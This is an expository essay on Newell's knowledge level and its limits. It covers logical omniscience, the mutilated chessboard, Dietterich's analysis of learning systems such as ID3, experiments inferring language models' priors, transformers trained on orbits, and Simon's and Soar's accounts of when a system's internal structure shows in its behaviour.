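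It is easy to see that "it is raining" and "Paris is in France" do not conflict, but beliefs that connect many propositions with "if", "or" and "not" can be much harder to check. Truth tables are the crudest method, and cleverer ones are often quick even with these beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, however, that checking a finite set of such sentences for consistency is "NP-complete". This means that it is among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found, so computer scientists expect that no method is fast in every case. There are probably logical truths with fewer than 100 basic propositions whose shortest proof in an ordinary system would be astronomically long.

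First-order logic adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic. No program, however fast, can decide in every case whether a first-order sentence is logically valid, because that is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case.

Hidden contradictions make things worse for the observer, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose the woman has written down the dinner as Tuesday in one place and Wednesday in another, and believes both notes without noticing the conflict. The closure of her beliefs then includes the statement that staying at home will get her to the restaurant. The principle of rationality selects every action for every goal, so the observer can predict nothing. Newell raised this difficulty and noted that, in general, no finite amount of effort is certain to find or remove a contradiction.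 The responses he mentioned include developing logics that can withdraw a conclusion and using logic only for a limited part of a larger system.

Even an agent with unlimited time would have little use for most of what follows from its knowledge. For example, "today is Monday" implies "today is Monday or the moon is hollow". Doyle summed up the only guidance that logic offers a reasoner as "If it's sound, do it!", and pointed out that a worthless inference can have exactly the same logical form as a valuable one. To choose between them, an agent needs some idea of how useful a conclusion is and how much effort it will take to reach.

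### A board that dominoes cannot cover

Newell's slogan was that representation equals knowledge plus access. Differences in access can be much larger than the one between the two ways of searching a telephone directory, as a puzzle he discussed illustrates.

A chessboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two adjacent ones, so 32 dominoes can cover the board. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares leaves 62, which is the right number for 31 dominoes. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining squares?

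Someone who tries to answer by placing dominoes will get stuck, take a few back and try again. After an hour they will have learned very little, because so many arrangements remain untried. But opposite corners of a chessboard are the same colour, so removing two opposite corners leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, and no arrangement can work.

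Counting the colours adds no new fact about the board, because a square's colour depends only on its row and column. So at the knowledge level, a person who understands the rules knows from the start that the task is impossible. An observer who considered only her knowledge and goals would predict that she wouldn't try to cover the board, even for a prize. To predict that she'll spend the evening trying, the observer has to know that she is thinking about placements and not about totals.

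Newell meant this story partly as a criticism of his own field. Researchers had come to treat representation as where the real intelligence lay, because nobody had found a reasonable way to state the problem of finding a good representation in a form a program could work on.

His audience had also seen a larger case in resolution, a method of machine proof that Alan Robinson published in 1965. Many researchers hoped it would serve as a general reasoning engine, but within about five years it was clear that it was not powerful enough for theorems that people find hard. A later result showed one reason such a method can fail. The pigeonhole principle is the obvious truth that if n + 1 pigeons go into n holes, two of them must share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Haken proved in 1985 that any resolution proof of this principle grows at least exponentially with n. Two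 years later, Buss showed that proofs of it in a standard textbook system grow far more slowly, as a polynomial in n.

The damaged chessboard is a form of the pigeonhole problem, since covering it with dominoes would mean pairing each of the 32 squares of one colour with a different one of the 30 squares of the other. Suppose two machines that differ only in their proof system start with the pigeonhole premises for some large n. They have the same knowledge by Newell's definition, but one may finish the proof while the other can't finish in any practical amount of time.

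### Logics for agents who miss things

Philosophers had been working on a formal version of this problem since Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the starting point of most later work on the logic of knowledge. The usual model represents an agent's knowledge as the set of possible worlds it does not rule out, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. The agent knows whatever is true in all of them.

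Closure then follows. Suppose that in every world the woman has not ruled out, today is Monday and the restaurant closes on Mondays. The restaurant is closed today in any world where both are true, so it is closed today in all of her worlds, and she knows it. The problem of logical omniscience is that, by the same argument, she knows every consequence of what she knows, however remote, and also every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds.

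Newell read Hintikka as insisting that a person can know P, and know that P implies Q, without knowing Q. The possible-worlds models that grew out of Hintikka's work do not allow this, and they include nothing about how the agent thinks. Their predictions match those of the knowledge level, for example that someone who has just learned the axioms of arithmetic will answer at once that there is no largest prime number.

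In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) criticised these models and proposed a logic intended to be more practical to compute with. It separates explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. So that agents need not explicitly believe everything that follows from their explicit beliefs, Levesque replaced possible worlds with "situations", in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. "If P then Q" holds when P is false or Q is true. If P is both true and false in a situation, then P and "if P then Q" both hold there, even if Q does not. An agent can therefore explicitly believe P and "if P then Q" without explicitly believing Q.

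If the observer predicts from explicit beliefs alone, the woman may now go to the locked restaurant. But the logic permits this lapse however easy the inference is. She could stand at the door, knowing it is Monday, read "closed on Mondays", and still expect dinner. The logic also requires anyone who explicitly believes that it is Monday to explicitly believe that it is Monday or the moon is hollow. Levesque's distinction between what agents already believe and what they would have to work out does concern something internal to them. But the logic draws this line in the same place for every agent, whether they have had a minute to think or a week.

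In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985, expanded in 1988), Fagin and Halpern extended Levesque's logic to several agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs. They also proposed a logic of awareness, based on the idea that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. The observer lists the sentences the agent is aware of, and the agent explicitly believes a sentence if it believes it implicitly and the sentence is on the list.

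This sensibly predicts that someone who has never heard of prime numbers has no explicit beliefs about the largest one, whatever axioms she has accepted. It is less help with the chessboard, because the person pushing dominoes around is aware of the dominoes and of the black and white squares. To predict her behaviour correctly, the observer has to leave the sentence stating that the board cannot be covered off her awareness list. An observer can leave off any sentence in the same way, so an awareness list can be made to fit any oversight afterwards, much as Shah's utility function fits any behaviour. The list predicts behaviour only if the observer can write it beforehand, which requires knowing what the agent has noticed and how far her reasoning has got. The logic can represent these facts, but the observer must get them from another source.

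Another of Fagin and Halpern's logics divides an agent's beliefs among separate frames of mind, and the agent combines beliefs only within a frame. This would explain how Dietterich's Garfield could fail to connect the lasagna with the refrigerator door. The woman's two notes about the dinner could also be in different frames, in which case nothing about umbrellas would follow from them. Here too, without independent evidence of where the divisions fall, an observer can explain almost any lapse by dividing the beliefs suitably.

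The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a drawback of such repairs. People who know that it is both raining and cold can generally be relied on to know that it is cold. Possible-worlds models predict this without a special rule, because in them agents know everything that follows from what they know. An awareness list may contain the whole sentence but not its second half, so the observer has to add a rule to recover the prediction.

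Some logicians have gone further and included the process of reasoning in the logic. In *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics* (1986), an agent has a finite set of beliefs at each moment, and the set changes step by step. At step 0 the woman believes that the restaurant closes on Mondays and that today is Monday. At step 1 she adds that it is closed today, and at step 2 that she should ring her friend. If she has to leave the house after step 0, she goes to the restaurant. The paper outlines a series of these logics. In the most elaborate, the agent can reason about itself and the passing of time, and can give up beliefs. An observer with a model like this could predict when the woman will realise her mistake. But they would need to know which inferences she makes at each step and how long a step takes, which makes this a symbol-level model, though it is written in logical notation.

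The encyclopedia also describes a less intrusive approach, which Artemov and Kuznets took in 2014. Their logics replace "the agent knows this" with "the agent knows this on the basis of that evidence". Whenever such a statement is derivable, it must be possible to find a proof of the thing known in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the evidence and of the statement. A student who has only the axioms cannot yet claim to know that there is no largest prime, but once she has Euclid's proof in front of her, she can know it on that basis. An observer can sometimes check whether she has the proof by looking at the book on her desk, but this doesn't show whether she has understood it.

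### The case for an ideal reasoner

Another response keeps the logic but reinterprets what it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this response with Levesque and with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in papers of 1991 and 1999. On this view, the axioms describe an idealised or implicit kind of knowledge, closer to what an agent could know in principle than to what people ordinarily mean by "know". A person who fails to see that the board cannot be covered is then no counterexample, since the impossibility does follow from what she knows. But this account still leaves out how she thinks, so an observer can use it to identify what she has the information to work out, but not to predict what she will do this evening.

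For some purposes that idealisation is enough. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, defends it because without it, the noise and arbitrariness of what real people happen to know would hide the deep structure of knowledge. Alexander's agents take no actions. He compares them to a system shut in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems all day. If an agent never has to act by a deadline, ignoring how long its thinking takes does no harm. But Newell's agents do have to act, and he introduced knowledge to predict what they would do.

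Defenders of ideal reasoners often compare them to the frictionless surfaces of elementary physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this comparison and the objection that physicists later put friction back in, while many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. The objection does not apply to Newell, who expected the symbol level to supply the missing friction. But it may not be possible to add the friction back smoothly. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, distinguishes reversible idealisations, which only simplify a quantity, from irreversible ones. Closure looks more like an irreversible idealisation.

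More speed hardly helps an agent work out everything that follows from what it knows. A machine a thousand times faster can complete a truth table with only ten more propositions in the same time, and in first-order logic no machine can ever finish deriving all the consequences.

In his article *Minimal Rationality* (1981), Cherniak asked how rational a creature has to be to count as an agent, and answered that it need make only some of the valid inferences open to it. Which ones it makes may depend on rules of thumb, some of which may be unsound. This describes people much better than closure does, but it doesn't specify which inferences they will make, so nobody can compute a prediction from it. Whether the woman with the dominoes gives up after a minute or an hour depends on which inferences come easily to her, and the most useful thing an observer could find out is whether she has seen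 the puzzle before.

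## Can this level predict what a learning system will conclude?

A system that learns from examples often concludes more than its knowledge implies, whereas people who miss a consequence of what they know conclude less. For example, someone who eats three sour green apples and decides that green apples are sour has concluded something that doesn't follow from those three. Dietterich asked whether an observer can predict such conclusions from what the system knows and wants, and he decided that the observer cannot do so for systems that generalise.

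### Dietterich's definitions

Dietterich calls a system *predictable at the knowledge level* if an observer can predict its behaviour using the principle of rationality. To decide whether a system has learned, the observer must also be able to tell what it knows at a given moment. An observer who watches only briefly tends to underestimate this knowledge, because the system may not have needed some of it or may have acted before considering all of it. Dietterich therefore imagines giving the system unlimited computing time and memory before each action, and ascribes knowledge to it based on what it would then do. He calls the result the *computational-closure* description. It resembles logical closure but includes only what the system's own processes would eventually reach. A program *learns at the knowledge level* if this description changes over time.

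Nobody can run a program forever, so in practice the observer reads the code and judges whether more time would change the program's answers. Applying the definition may therefore require knowing how the system works, which the definition itself leaves out.

### A stacking program and a database

Dietterich tried these definitions on three systems. One used explanation-based generalisation, in which a program proves that an example is correct and then keeps a general rule extracted from the proof. It had to judge whether one object could safely be stacked on another. It started with a theory from which it could prove the answer for any two objects, but slowly. If its user showed it that an object of volume 3 and density 2 was safe to stack on one of volume 5 and density 4, the program might derive from the proof the rule that x can go on y if x's volume times its density (here 6) is less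 than y's (here 20).

From then on, the program can multiply and compare instead of building a proof. It gives the same answers it would always have given with enough time, so an observer can predict them. By Dietterich's definition, it has learned nothing at the knowledge level, because it has only become faster.

The same verdict applies to chess grandmasters. A novice who has heard the rules could in principle work out perfect play, so years of study would add no knowledge. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986), an earlier version of the analysis, calls this result "very unsatisfying" and proposes treating the grandmaster as two systems. One knows the rules and could search through every continuation. The other stores patterns for recognising good and bad positions, and this store does gain knowledge. Whether a player has learned then depends on where the observer draws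 the system's boundary.

The next system was a database written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. After a user types in that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, Prolog answers "yes" when asked whether Socrates is mortal. It answers "no" when asked the same about Homer, which Dietterich reads as "don't know". If the user adds that Homer is a man, the answer changes to "yes". Prolog now knows something it could not have worked out before, and an observer who has seen what the user typed can predict every answer.

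### ID3 and the two squares

The remaining system, Ross Quinlan's program ID3, learns to classify objects by building a decision tree, a series of questions about an object's features that ends in a class. In Dietterich's example, every object is pretty or ugly, red or black, small or large, and a circle or a square. Colour, size and shape can combine in eight ways.

1. The user shows ID3 a small red square and labels it pretty. ID3 builds a tree with no questions, which calls everything pretty, including a large black circle.
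2. The user shows it a large black square and labels it ugly. ID3 now builds a tree with one question, about colour. Red things are pretty and black things are ugly, so the large black circle has become ugly.

Size would have separated the two squares just as well as colour, and Dietterich describes ID3's choice between them as arbitrary.

An observer who knows only the examples, and that ID3 aims to answer correctly, can predict its answers for small red squares and large black squares but for nothing else. Even if the three features together determine whether an object is pretty, the first example leaves 2^7, or 128, ways of labelling the other seven combinations of features, and the second leaves 64 ways of labelling the remaining six.

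Dietterich tries crediting ID3 with a prior belief that either everything is pretty or everything is ugly. The pretty red square rules out the second possibility, so everything must be pretty, which is what ID3 concludes. But the ugly black square contradicts this, and the principle of rationality gives no definite prediction from contradictory beliefs.

No fixed set of starting beliefs can imply ID3's first answer and then only its second, because in ordinary logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If the starting beliefs and the first example implied that the large black circle is pretty, that conclusion would still follow after the second example, when ID3 calls the circle ugly.

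Dietterich predicts the change by looking at the symbol level, where ID3 stores what it has learned as a decision tree and prefers the smallest tree that fits the examples. After one example, the smallest tree has no tests. After two, that tree no longer fits, and the smallest trees that do fit test a single feature, either colour or size. Both trees classify the large black circle as ugly, so an observer who knows about ID3's preference can predict the new answer.

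The preference doesn't determine every answer, though. ID3 classifies a large red circle as pretty if it sorts by colour and as ugly if it sorts by size, and the answer depends on this choice for four of the eight combinations. To predict those answers, the observer needs to know another detail of the program, such as which feature it picks when two do equally well.

An observer could still credit a learning program with different starting beliefs for each problem. In 1986, Dietterich considered this for AQ11, which had derived rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants. He thought it absurd, because the observer would have to say that AQ11 began with beliefs about soybeans and about every other subject anyone applied it to. He conjectured that no single set of logical axioms about the world could replace a preference for, say, short rules.

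He allowed one exception, which came from the computer scientist Benjamin Grosof. If a program can express only a finite number of rules, an observer can say it believes that one of them is true, and use the examples to eliminate those that don't fit. *Declarative Bias* (Russell and Grosof, 1990) argued more generally that committing to a set of possible rules is equivalent to believing a certain logical sentence. But ID3 also prefers some of the remaining rules to others, and the logical sentence doesn't express that preference.

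### Three classes of learning system

Dietterich's definitions produce three classes, which he named as follows.

| Class | Example | Predictable at the knowledge level | Learns at the knowledge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-level learning | Stacking program | yes | no |
| Determined knowledge-level learning | Prolog database | yes | yes |
| Non-determined knowledge-level learning | ID3 | no | yes |

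For systems in ID3's class, the knowledge level also loses its value as a specification. A designer can check a faster stacking program against the answers its original theory implies. But ID3's two examples don't imply that sorting by colour is right or that sorting by size is wrong.

This difficulty extends beyond decision trees because, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states, deductive logic alone does not force any relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not. Every learner that generalises needs an inductive bias, which the examples do not supply.

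### Crediting a learner with a prior

The obvious reply to Dietterich is that an inductive bias is itself a belief, which the learner holds without certainty. The online essay *Inductive Bias* takes this view, comparing inductive biases to other beliefs, which are helpful if true and harmful if false. Grosof and Russell (1990), in *Shift of Bias As Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, expressed the view in logic by representing biases as default beliefs, ranked by priority, which the learner gives up when observations contradict them. For example, ID3 might believe by default that everything belongs to one class and, if observations contradict this, that colour determines the class. These defaults give both of its answers about the large black circle. Grosof and Russell left open what would justify the defaults and their ranking.

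Probabilities serve the same purpose. Suppose an observer credits ID3 with a prior, meaning a set of probabilities it holds before seeing any examples. The rules "everything is pretty" and "everything is ugly" each get a weight of 4. The six rules that use a single feature, such as "red things are pretty and black things are ugly", each get a weight of 1.

After the pretty red square, the rules that remain are "everything is pretty", with a weight of 4, and three single-feature rules with a combined weight of 3. All three make the large black circle ugly, so the probability that it is pretty is 4/7, and ID3 should call it pretty. The ugly black square then eliminates "everything is pretty" and the rule about shape. The remaining rules, about colour and size, both make the circle ugly. Giving colour slightly more weight than size also produces ID3's other answers. The prior stays the same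 throughout, but the probability that the circle is pretty falls from 4/7 to 0 because of the new evidence, whereas adding evidence can't overturn a deduction.

Dietterich's conclusion about ID3 is too strong if an observer may ascribe probabilities. He recognised this possibility and called probability theory the best available tool for extending the knowledge level. But he classed probability theory as a symbol-level mechanism, because it is hard to assign probabilities without first choosing a vocabulary.

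The choice of features matters. Suppose we call an object "matched" if it is either small and red or large and black. Size, shape and whether it is matched identify an object as completely as size, shape and colour do. But both of the training squares are matched, so a program that used these features and preferred small decision trees would have to sort by size. It would disagree with ID3 about large red circles, even though both had received the same information.

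This makes the right prior hard to guess without knowing the program's vocabulary. An observer can still ascribe a prior by assigning probabilities to the 256 ways of labelling the eight combinations, which doesn't require any particular features.

An observer can also construct a prior that fits any behaviour after seeing it, as with Shah's utility function. A prior therefore helps predict behaviour only if the observer can find it beforehand.

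### Looking for the prior from outside

One way to find it is to give the learner a choice like the one between colour and size and see which feature it uses. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports such a test on GPT-3, an early large language model. The prompt contained labelled examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. GPT-3 was strongly biased towards using the sentiment of a text rather than surface features such as punctuation. Instructions and better-chosen labels often changed which feature it used, but strong biases were hard to overcome. An observer can learn a good deal this way without looking inside the system, but only about features they have thought to compare.

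A more ambitious method tries to recover a model's whole prior. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths repeatedly asked GPT-4 for a prediction, generated new data from its answer, and asked again. If the model treats its prompt as evidence and draws each answer at random from its updated beliefs, its answers should eventually follow the same distribution as its prior. For coins, GPT-4's prior seemed to be concentrated on those that always land heads or always land tails.

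*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a more mundane explanation. Suppose a model has no prior and simply repeats the proportion it sees. If it is told that 6 of 10 tosses were heads, it predicts 60 in 100, and the experimenter simulates 10 new tosses with a 60% chance of heads for the next round. The number of heads varies randomly from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, after which it cannot change. The experimenter ends up with a "false prior" created by the procedure.

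They proposed starting from different counts to check whether the final pattern changes. GPT-4o mini's pattern did change, much as it would for a model that only repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with the same pattern from every start, centred on fair coins. When asked how long a man of a given age would live, all six models they tested passed the check. So an observer can sometimes infer a model's prior from its behaviour, but first has to establish how the model turns its beliefs into answers, which may vary from one question to the next even for the same model.

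Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the prior reply in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on mixtures of simple tasks. In one task, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next. It can memorise the urns used in training and identify which one the balls came from, or it can use a general method that works for any urn.

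Their formula for the balance between the two is a contest between fit and simplicity. If N is the number of training steps and D the number of different tasks, the log odds in favour of memorising are

γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training data. ΔK^β is how much more complex memorising is, measured by compressing the code and data each method needs and raising each compressed size to the power β. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later, the advantage in fit can outweigh it, and the network switches to memorising.

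Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the networks' outputs closely after fitting only α, β and γ, without looking at the networks' weights. In the urn task, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.97. This is strong evidence against any claim that predicting induction requires a full account of the mechanism.

But they knew more than the networks' knowledge and goals. They knew the exact training data, had worked out the two candidate methods in advance, and assumed regularities that earlier research had found in neural networks. The penalty for complexity, β, fell as they widened one of the network's layers, so an observer who knew the data but not the width would have to fit the prior again from behaviour. The tests covered only sequences of the kind the networks had trained on.

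### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a network has to apply its learning to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule which assumed the planets had not moved.

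An observer can't infer from a network's accurate predictions of orbits that it knows Newton's laws. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. The difference between the two approaches appears in new problems, such as finding the force on a planet, which Newton's theory gives but Kepler's ellipses do not.

Vafa and colleagues therefore studied how the network generalised from small amounts of new data. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, where the target was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They retrained a copy of the network on each dataset and compared its predictions for new cases with those of a model given the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly. The network often made similar predictions for solar systems in very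 different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

They also retrained it to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found five different formulas on five samples of solar systems, all nonsensical. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The task was feasible, because a simple method with access to the true masses and distances led to Newton's law on all five samples.

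A smaller test involved OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force for ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. The models' training data included plenty of physics, but the prompt did not say the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. The test is therefore weak evidence about what the models could do with a clearer question.

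Such a system may instead learn to group situations by what can come next, if that is all its training requires. Networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on the board game Othello seem to have done this. They nearly always proposed legal moves. When retrained to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

The researchers describe this as relying on heuristics that fail to generalise, but their results show that learning to predict Othello moves helped a transformer with a task it had never seen. It correctly judged which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer trained from scratch.

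### Why the network missed Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit network failed because of specific design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each bin. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring bins were no more related than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn the layout of space from the data, and did so only roughly. In a simpler test using waves, reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the network's internal map.

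That result is hard to explain by what the network knew, because it learned more about how positions relate when wider bins gave it less information about each position.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. This network predicted orbits well, but it did so by fitting ellipses. To get Newton's approach, they had to limit how many past positions the network received. They measured how accurately they could read various quantities from the network's internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 100 past positions as input, the measurements that define an ellipse scored about 0.998 and forces about 0.9. With only two, forces scored about 0.999 and the ellipse measurements about 0.9. Two positions are enough for Newton's method if the time between them is short, because together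 they indicate where the planet is and how it is moving.

Both networks had the same task and the same kind of training data. An observer could describe one network's short window as a limit on what it knew at any moment, but would still have to find out about the window. The observer also couldn't have identified the Newtonian network by looking for good predictions, since the network that fitted ellipses was more accurate over long stretches.

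Liu and colleagues used simpler data than Vafa's team. Also, finding a force encoded in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, which is partly why Vafa's team tested behaviour on new tasks. The short-window network might still do badly at those tasks.

Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee a prediction either. ID3's bias can be stated in one sentence, but large networks have many biases that interact. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a study of methods for changing particular facts in a trained model, warns that implicit biases can override one that a designer deliberately introduced. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), choosing an architecture or training method to suit a given dataset is still largely trial and error, even for people who can inspect every part of the network.

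## When does a system's internal structure show in its behaviour?

The two examples were consistent with sorting objects by colour or by size, so ID3's answers depended on a detail of its program. Yet people often predict what machines, animals and companies will do without knowing those details. In lectures in 1968, Newell's colleague Herbert Simon explained why such predictions work and when they fail.

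### Simon's bridge

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (3rd ed., 1996), Simon describes anything adapted to a purpose in terms of two environments. The inner environment is what the thing is made of and how its parts are organised, and the outer environment is the surroundings in which it works. A sundial tells the time well in Phoenix, less well in Boston and not at all in an Arctic winter, although its inner environment is the same in all three places.

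When the two environments suit each other, an observer can often predict a system's behaviour from its goal and surroundings alone. Someone who knew no biology could guess that many Arctic animals are white if they knew that the Arctic is snowy and that its animals hunt and hide by sight and are adapted to their surroundings. An economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often predict how it will change its prices after a new sales tax.

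Internal structure doesn't matter in these cases because many different structures would produce the same behaviour. Simon's example is a device that has to count a thousand pulses. It could be a wheel with a notch every twenty minutes of arc (a third of a degree), which gives 1,080 notches, or a row of ten electrical switches, which has 2^10, or 1,024, possible settings. Up to a thousand pulses, an observer can't tell from the outside which device it is. But if the pulses continue, the switches return to zero at the 1,024th and the wheel at the 1,080th.

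Simon claims that a well-adapted system's behaviour reflects its task until the task requires more than the inner environment can supply. Then the properties of the inner environment "show through". In ordinary use a bridge serves as a level surface for vehicles, and we learn about its materials only when it is overloaded. Even then we learn only about the properties that limited its performance. A counter that fails at 1,024 probably has ten two-state parts, but the failure doesn't indicate whether they are switches or transistors.

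### Three conditions to check

Simon's account suggests some things to check before relying on a prediction from knowledge and goals.

A system's internal structure can show in its behaviour when the system lacks time or memory. In an experiment by the psychologist Robert Seibel, people rested their fingers on ten buttons and pressed those whose lights came on. An observer could predict which buttons they would press from what they knew and wanted, but not how quickly they would press them. Their reaction times fell with practice according to a power law, with large gains early and ever smaller ones later. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987), in *Varieties of Learning in Soar*, reproduced this curve with Newell's program Soar by assuming that reaction time corresponds to the number of decisions the program makes. If the lights went out after half a second, the same internal structure would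 also affect which buttons people managed to press.

Dennett imagined two robot copies of a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally gets the same results by a different method. He argued that the beliefs and desires that predict Mary's actions will predict both robots' actions equally well, but he accepted that Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's. A test with a tight deadline might therefore tell the robots apart.

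A system's internal structure can also show in its behaviour when the situation differs from those the system is adapted to. Eighteenth-century clockmakers had to give a ship's clock many delicate properties that a clock on land doesn't need. Both kinds keep good time on a mantelpiece, so years of accurate timekeeping at home are no evidence that a clock will work at sea. Such a difference is harder to check for than a deadline, because a situation may look ordinary to the observer but be new to the system in a way that matters.

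The last case is damage. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, attribute many memory errors, slips of the tongue and perceptual illusions partly to the architecture of a normal mind. They also list causes at levels below the architecture, such as drugs, raised temperature and imperfections in the lens of the eye. A woman with a high fever may know where the restaurant is, want to go, and still set off in the wrong direction. Her record of arriving on time doesn't help much in predicting this, because she didn't have a fever on those occasions.

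These checks show when a prediction is risky, but seldom what will happen instead. An engineer has to know something about a bridge's steel to predict the load at which the bridge will fail.

### How Soar approaches the ideal

Designers can try to make a system's internal structure show as little as possible in its behaviour. Rosenbloom and colleagues measured Soar's intelligence by how closely it approximates a knowledge-level system. They distinguish this from generality, which is the range of goals a system can have, knowledge it can acquire and interactions it can have with its surroundings. By this definition, a program that knew only the rules of noughts and crosses, and used them fully, would be perfectly intelligent but hardly general.

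Soar treats every task as a search through a *problem space*, a set of possible states and the operators that change one state into another. If the preferences that its rules retrieve don't settle which operator to apply, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It then sets a subgoal of resolving the impasse, and can use all its knowledge to do so. When it succeeds, a process called *chunking* turns the episode into a new rule. The rule's conditions are the features of the original situation on which the result depended, and its action is to produce that result.

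Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues illustrate this with the subtraction 22 − 3 in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (1991). Soar started with nine operators, such as writing down a difference, borrowing from the next column and moving left, but no knowledge of when to use them. In outline, it proceeded as follows.

1. Every operator was acceptable and Soar had no reason to prefer any of them, so it reached an impasse.
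2. It began to try the operators out by looking ahead, starting with "write the difference", which a teacher might have recommended.
3. It could not write a difference in the right-hand column, because 3 is larger than 2. This was another impasse, and Soar resolved it by borrowing from the left-hand column, which turned the 2 into 12.
4. It could then write 9. It had been told that an answer in the current column counts as progress, so it marked "write the difference" as the best choice.
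5. Chunking stored what had worked. One new rule was, in effect, that if the aim is to write a difference and the bottom digit is greater than the top one, the best step is to borrow.

Soar needed only one or two such rules for each operator to solve every multi-column subtraction problem with a positive answer. The rules were general because Soar's reasoning about what to do next had never depended on the particular digits. It learned facts such as 12 − 3 = 9 separately for each pair of numbers.

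The advice mattered because Soar's only test for being finished was whether every column contained an answer. Without the advice, it could have settled on a procedure that filled every column with wrong digits.

Chunking suits this kind of knowledge because a procedure links situations to steps, and a chunk has the same form. Steier and colleagues measured the benefit in two systems that performed larger tasks. R1-Soar configured computers and had about a quarter of the abilities of R1, an existing expert system. Cypress-Soar designed sorting algorithms.

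| Where Soar used what it had learned | R1-Soar | Cypress-Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the same problem | 1.7 to 3.6 times less work | almost 70% fewer decisions |
| On the same problem again | 20 to 200 times less work | 90–97% fewer decisions |
| On a different problem | little effect | up to 20% fewer decisions |

R1-Soar's gain within a problem was smallest, a factor of 1.7, when it already had full guidance about which operators to choose, and largest when it had none.

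Much of this is what Dietterich called symbol-level learning, because Soar became faster at reaching answers it could already work out. A 200-fold reduction in work could determine whether an answer arrived in time. The last row shows that practice on one problem did not make Soar faster at everything. To predict where it would speed up, an observer would have to know which subgoals two problems shared.

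Learning could also slow Soar down, in principle enough to make it miss a deadline. This has no equivalent at the knowledge level, where extra knowledge never impairs performance. Soar made about ten decisions a second on the workstations of the time, and retrieving rules from memory was the main bottleneck. Adding rules made retrieval slower, and some rules took a very long time to match against the situation. By 1991 Rosenbloom and colleagues had a way to limit the time each rule took, but they were still working on the slowdown from having many rules.

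Soar could also learn rules that were too general. Suppose it is looking for the largest number in a set by comparing each number with the largest found so far. It has finished when no numbers are left to compare, which it detects by running out of things to do. Working out why it ran out would take too much computation, so chunking leaves the reasons out of the new rule. The rule can then apply in situations where it shouldn't.

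### Why Soar found it hard to be told things

It was much harder for Soar to learn a fact from being told it than to learn to subtract. Rosenbloom and colleagues explain the difficulty using an example in which Soar must recall the nonsense word "gaf" some time after it has been shown the word in a list.

1. The word arrives in Soar's working memory, where the next thing it perceives will displace it. To keep the word, Soar needs a new rule, and it can get one only by chunking.
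2. The rule should be "when asked for the list, retrieve *gaf*". The word has to be in the rule's action and not in its conditions.
3. The obvious way to get the word into the action is to make a copy of it in a subgoal. But to copy the word, Soar has to examine it, and chunking turns whatever the result depended on into a condition.
4. The new rule is therefore "when asked for the list, and *gaf* is present, retrieve *gaf*". It works only when Soar already has the word in front of it.

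They had Soar build the word from letters it could already produce. Soar could still use the word it had seen to decide which letter to try next, because chunking ignores preferences that only make a search faster. But it could not check the finished word against the original, since that comparison would put the original back into the conditions.

Soar solved this problem by first learning to recognise the word. Chunking can easily learn recognition because the word belongs in the rule's conditions, as in "if *gaf* is present, it has been seen before". Soar then assembled letters until it had a word that it recognised but had not been able to recall. If this was some other familiar word, it had to try again.

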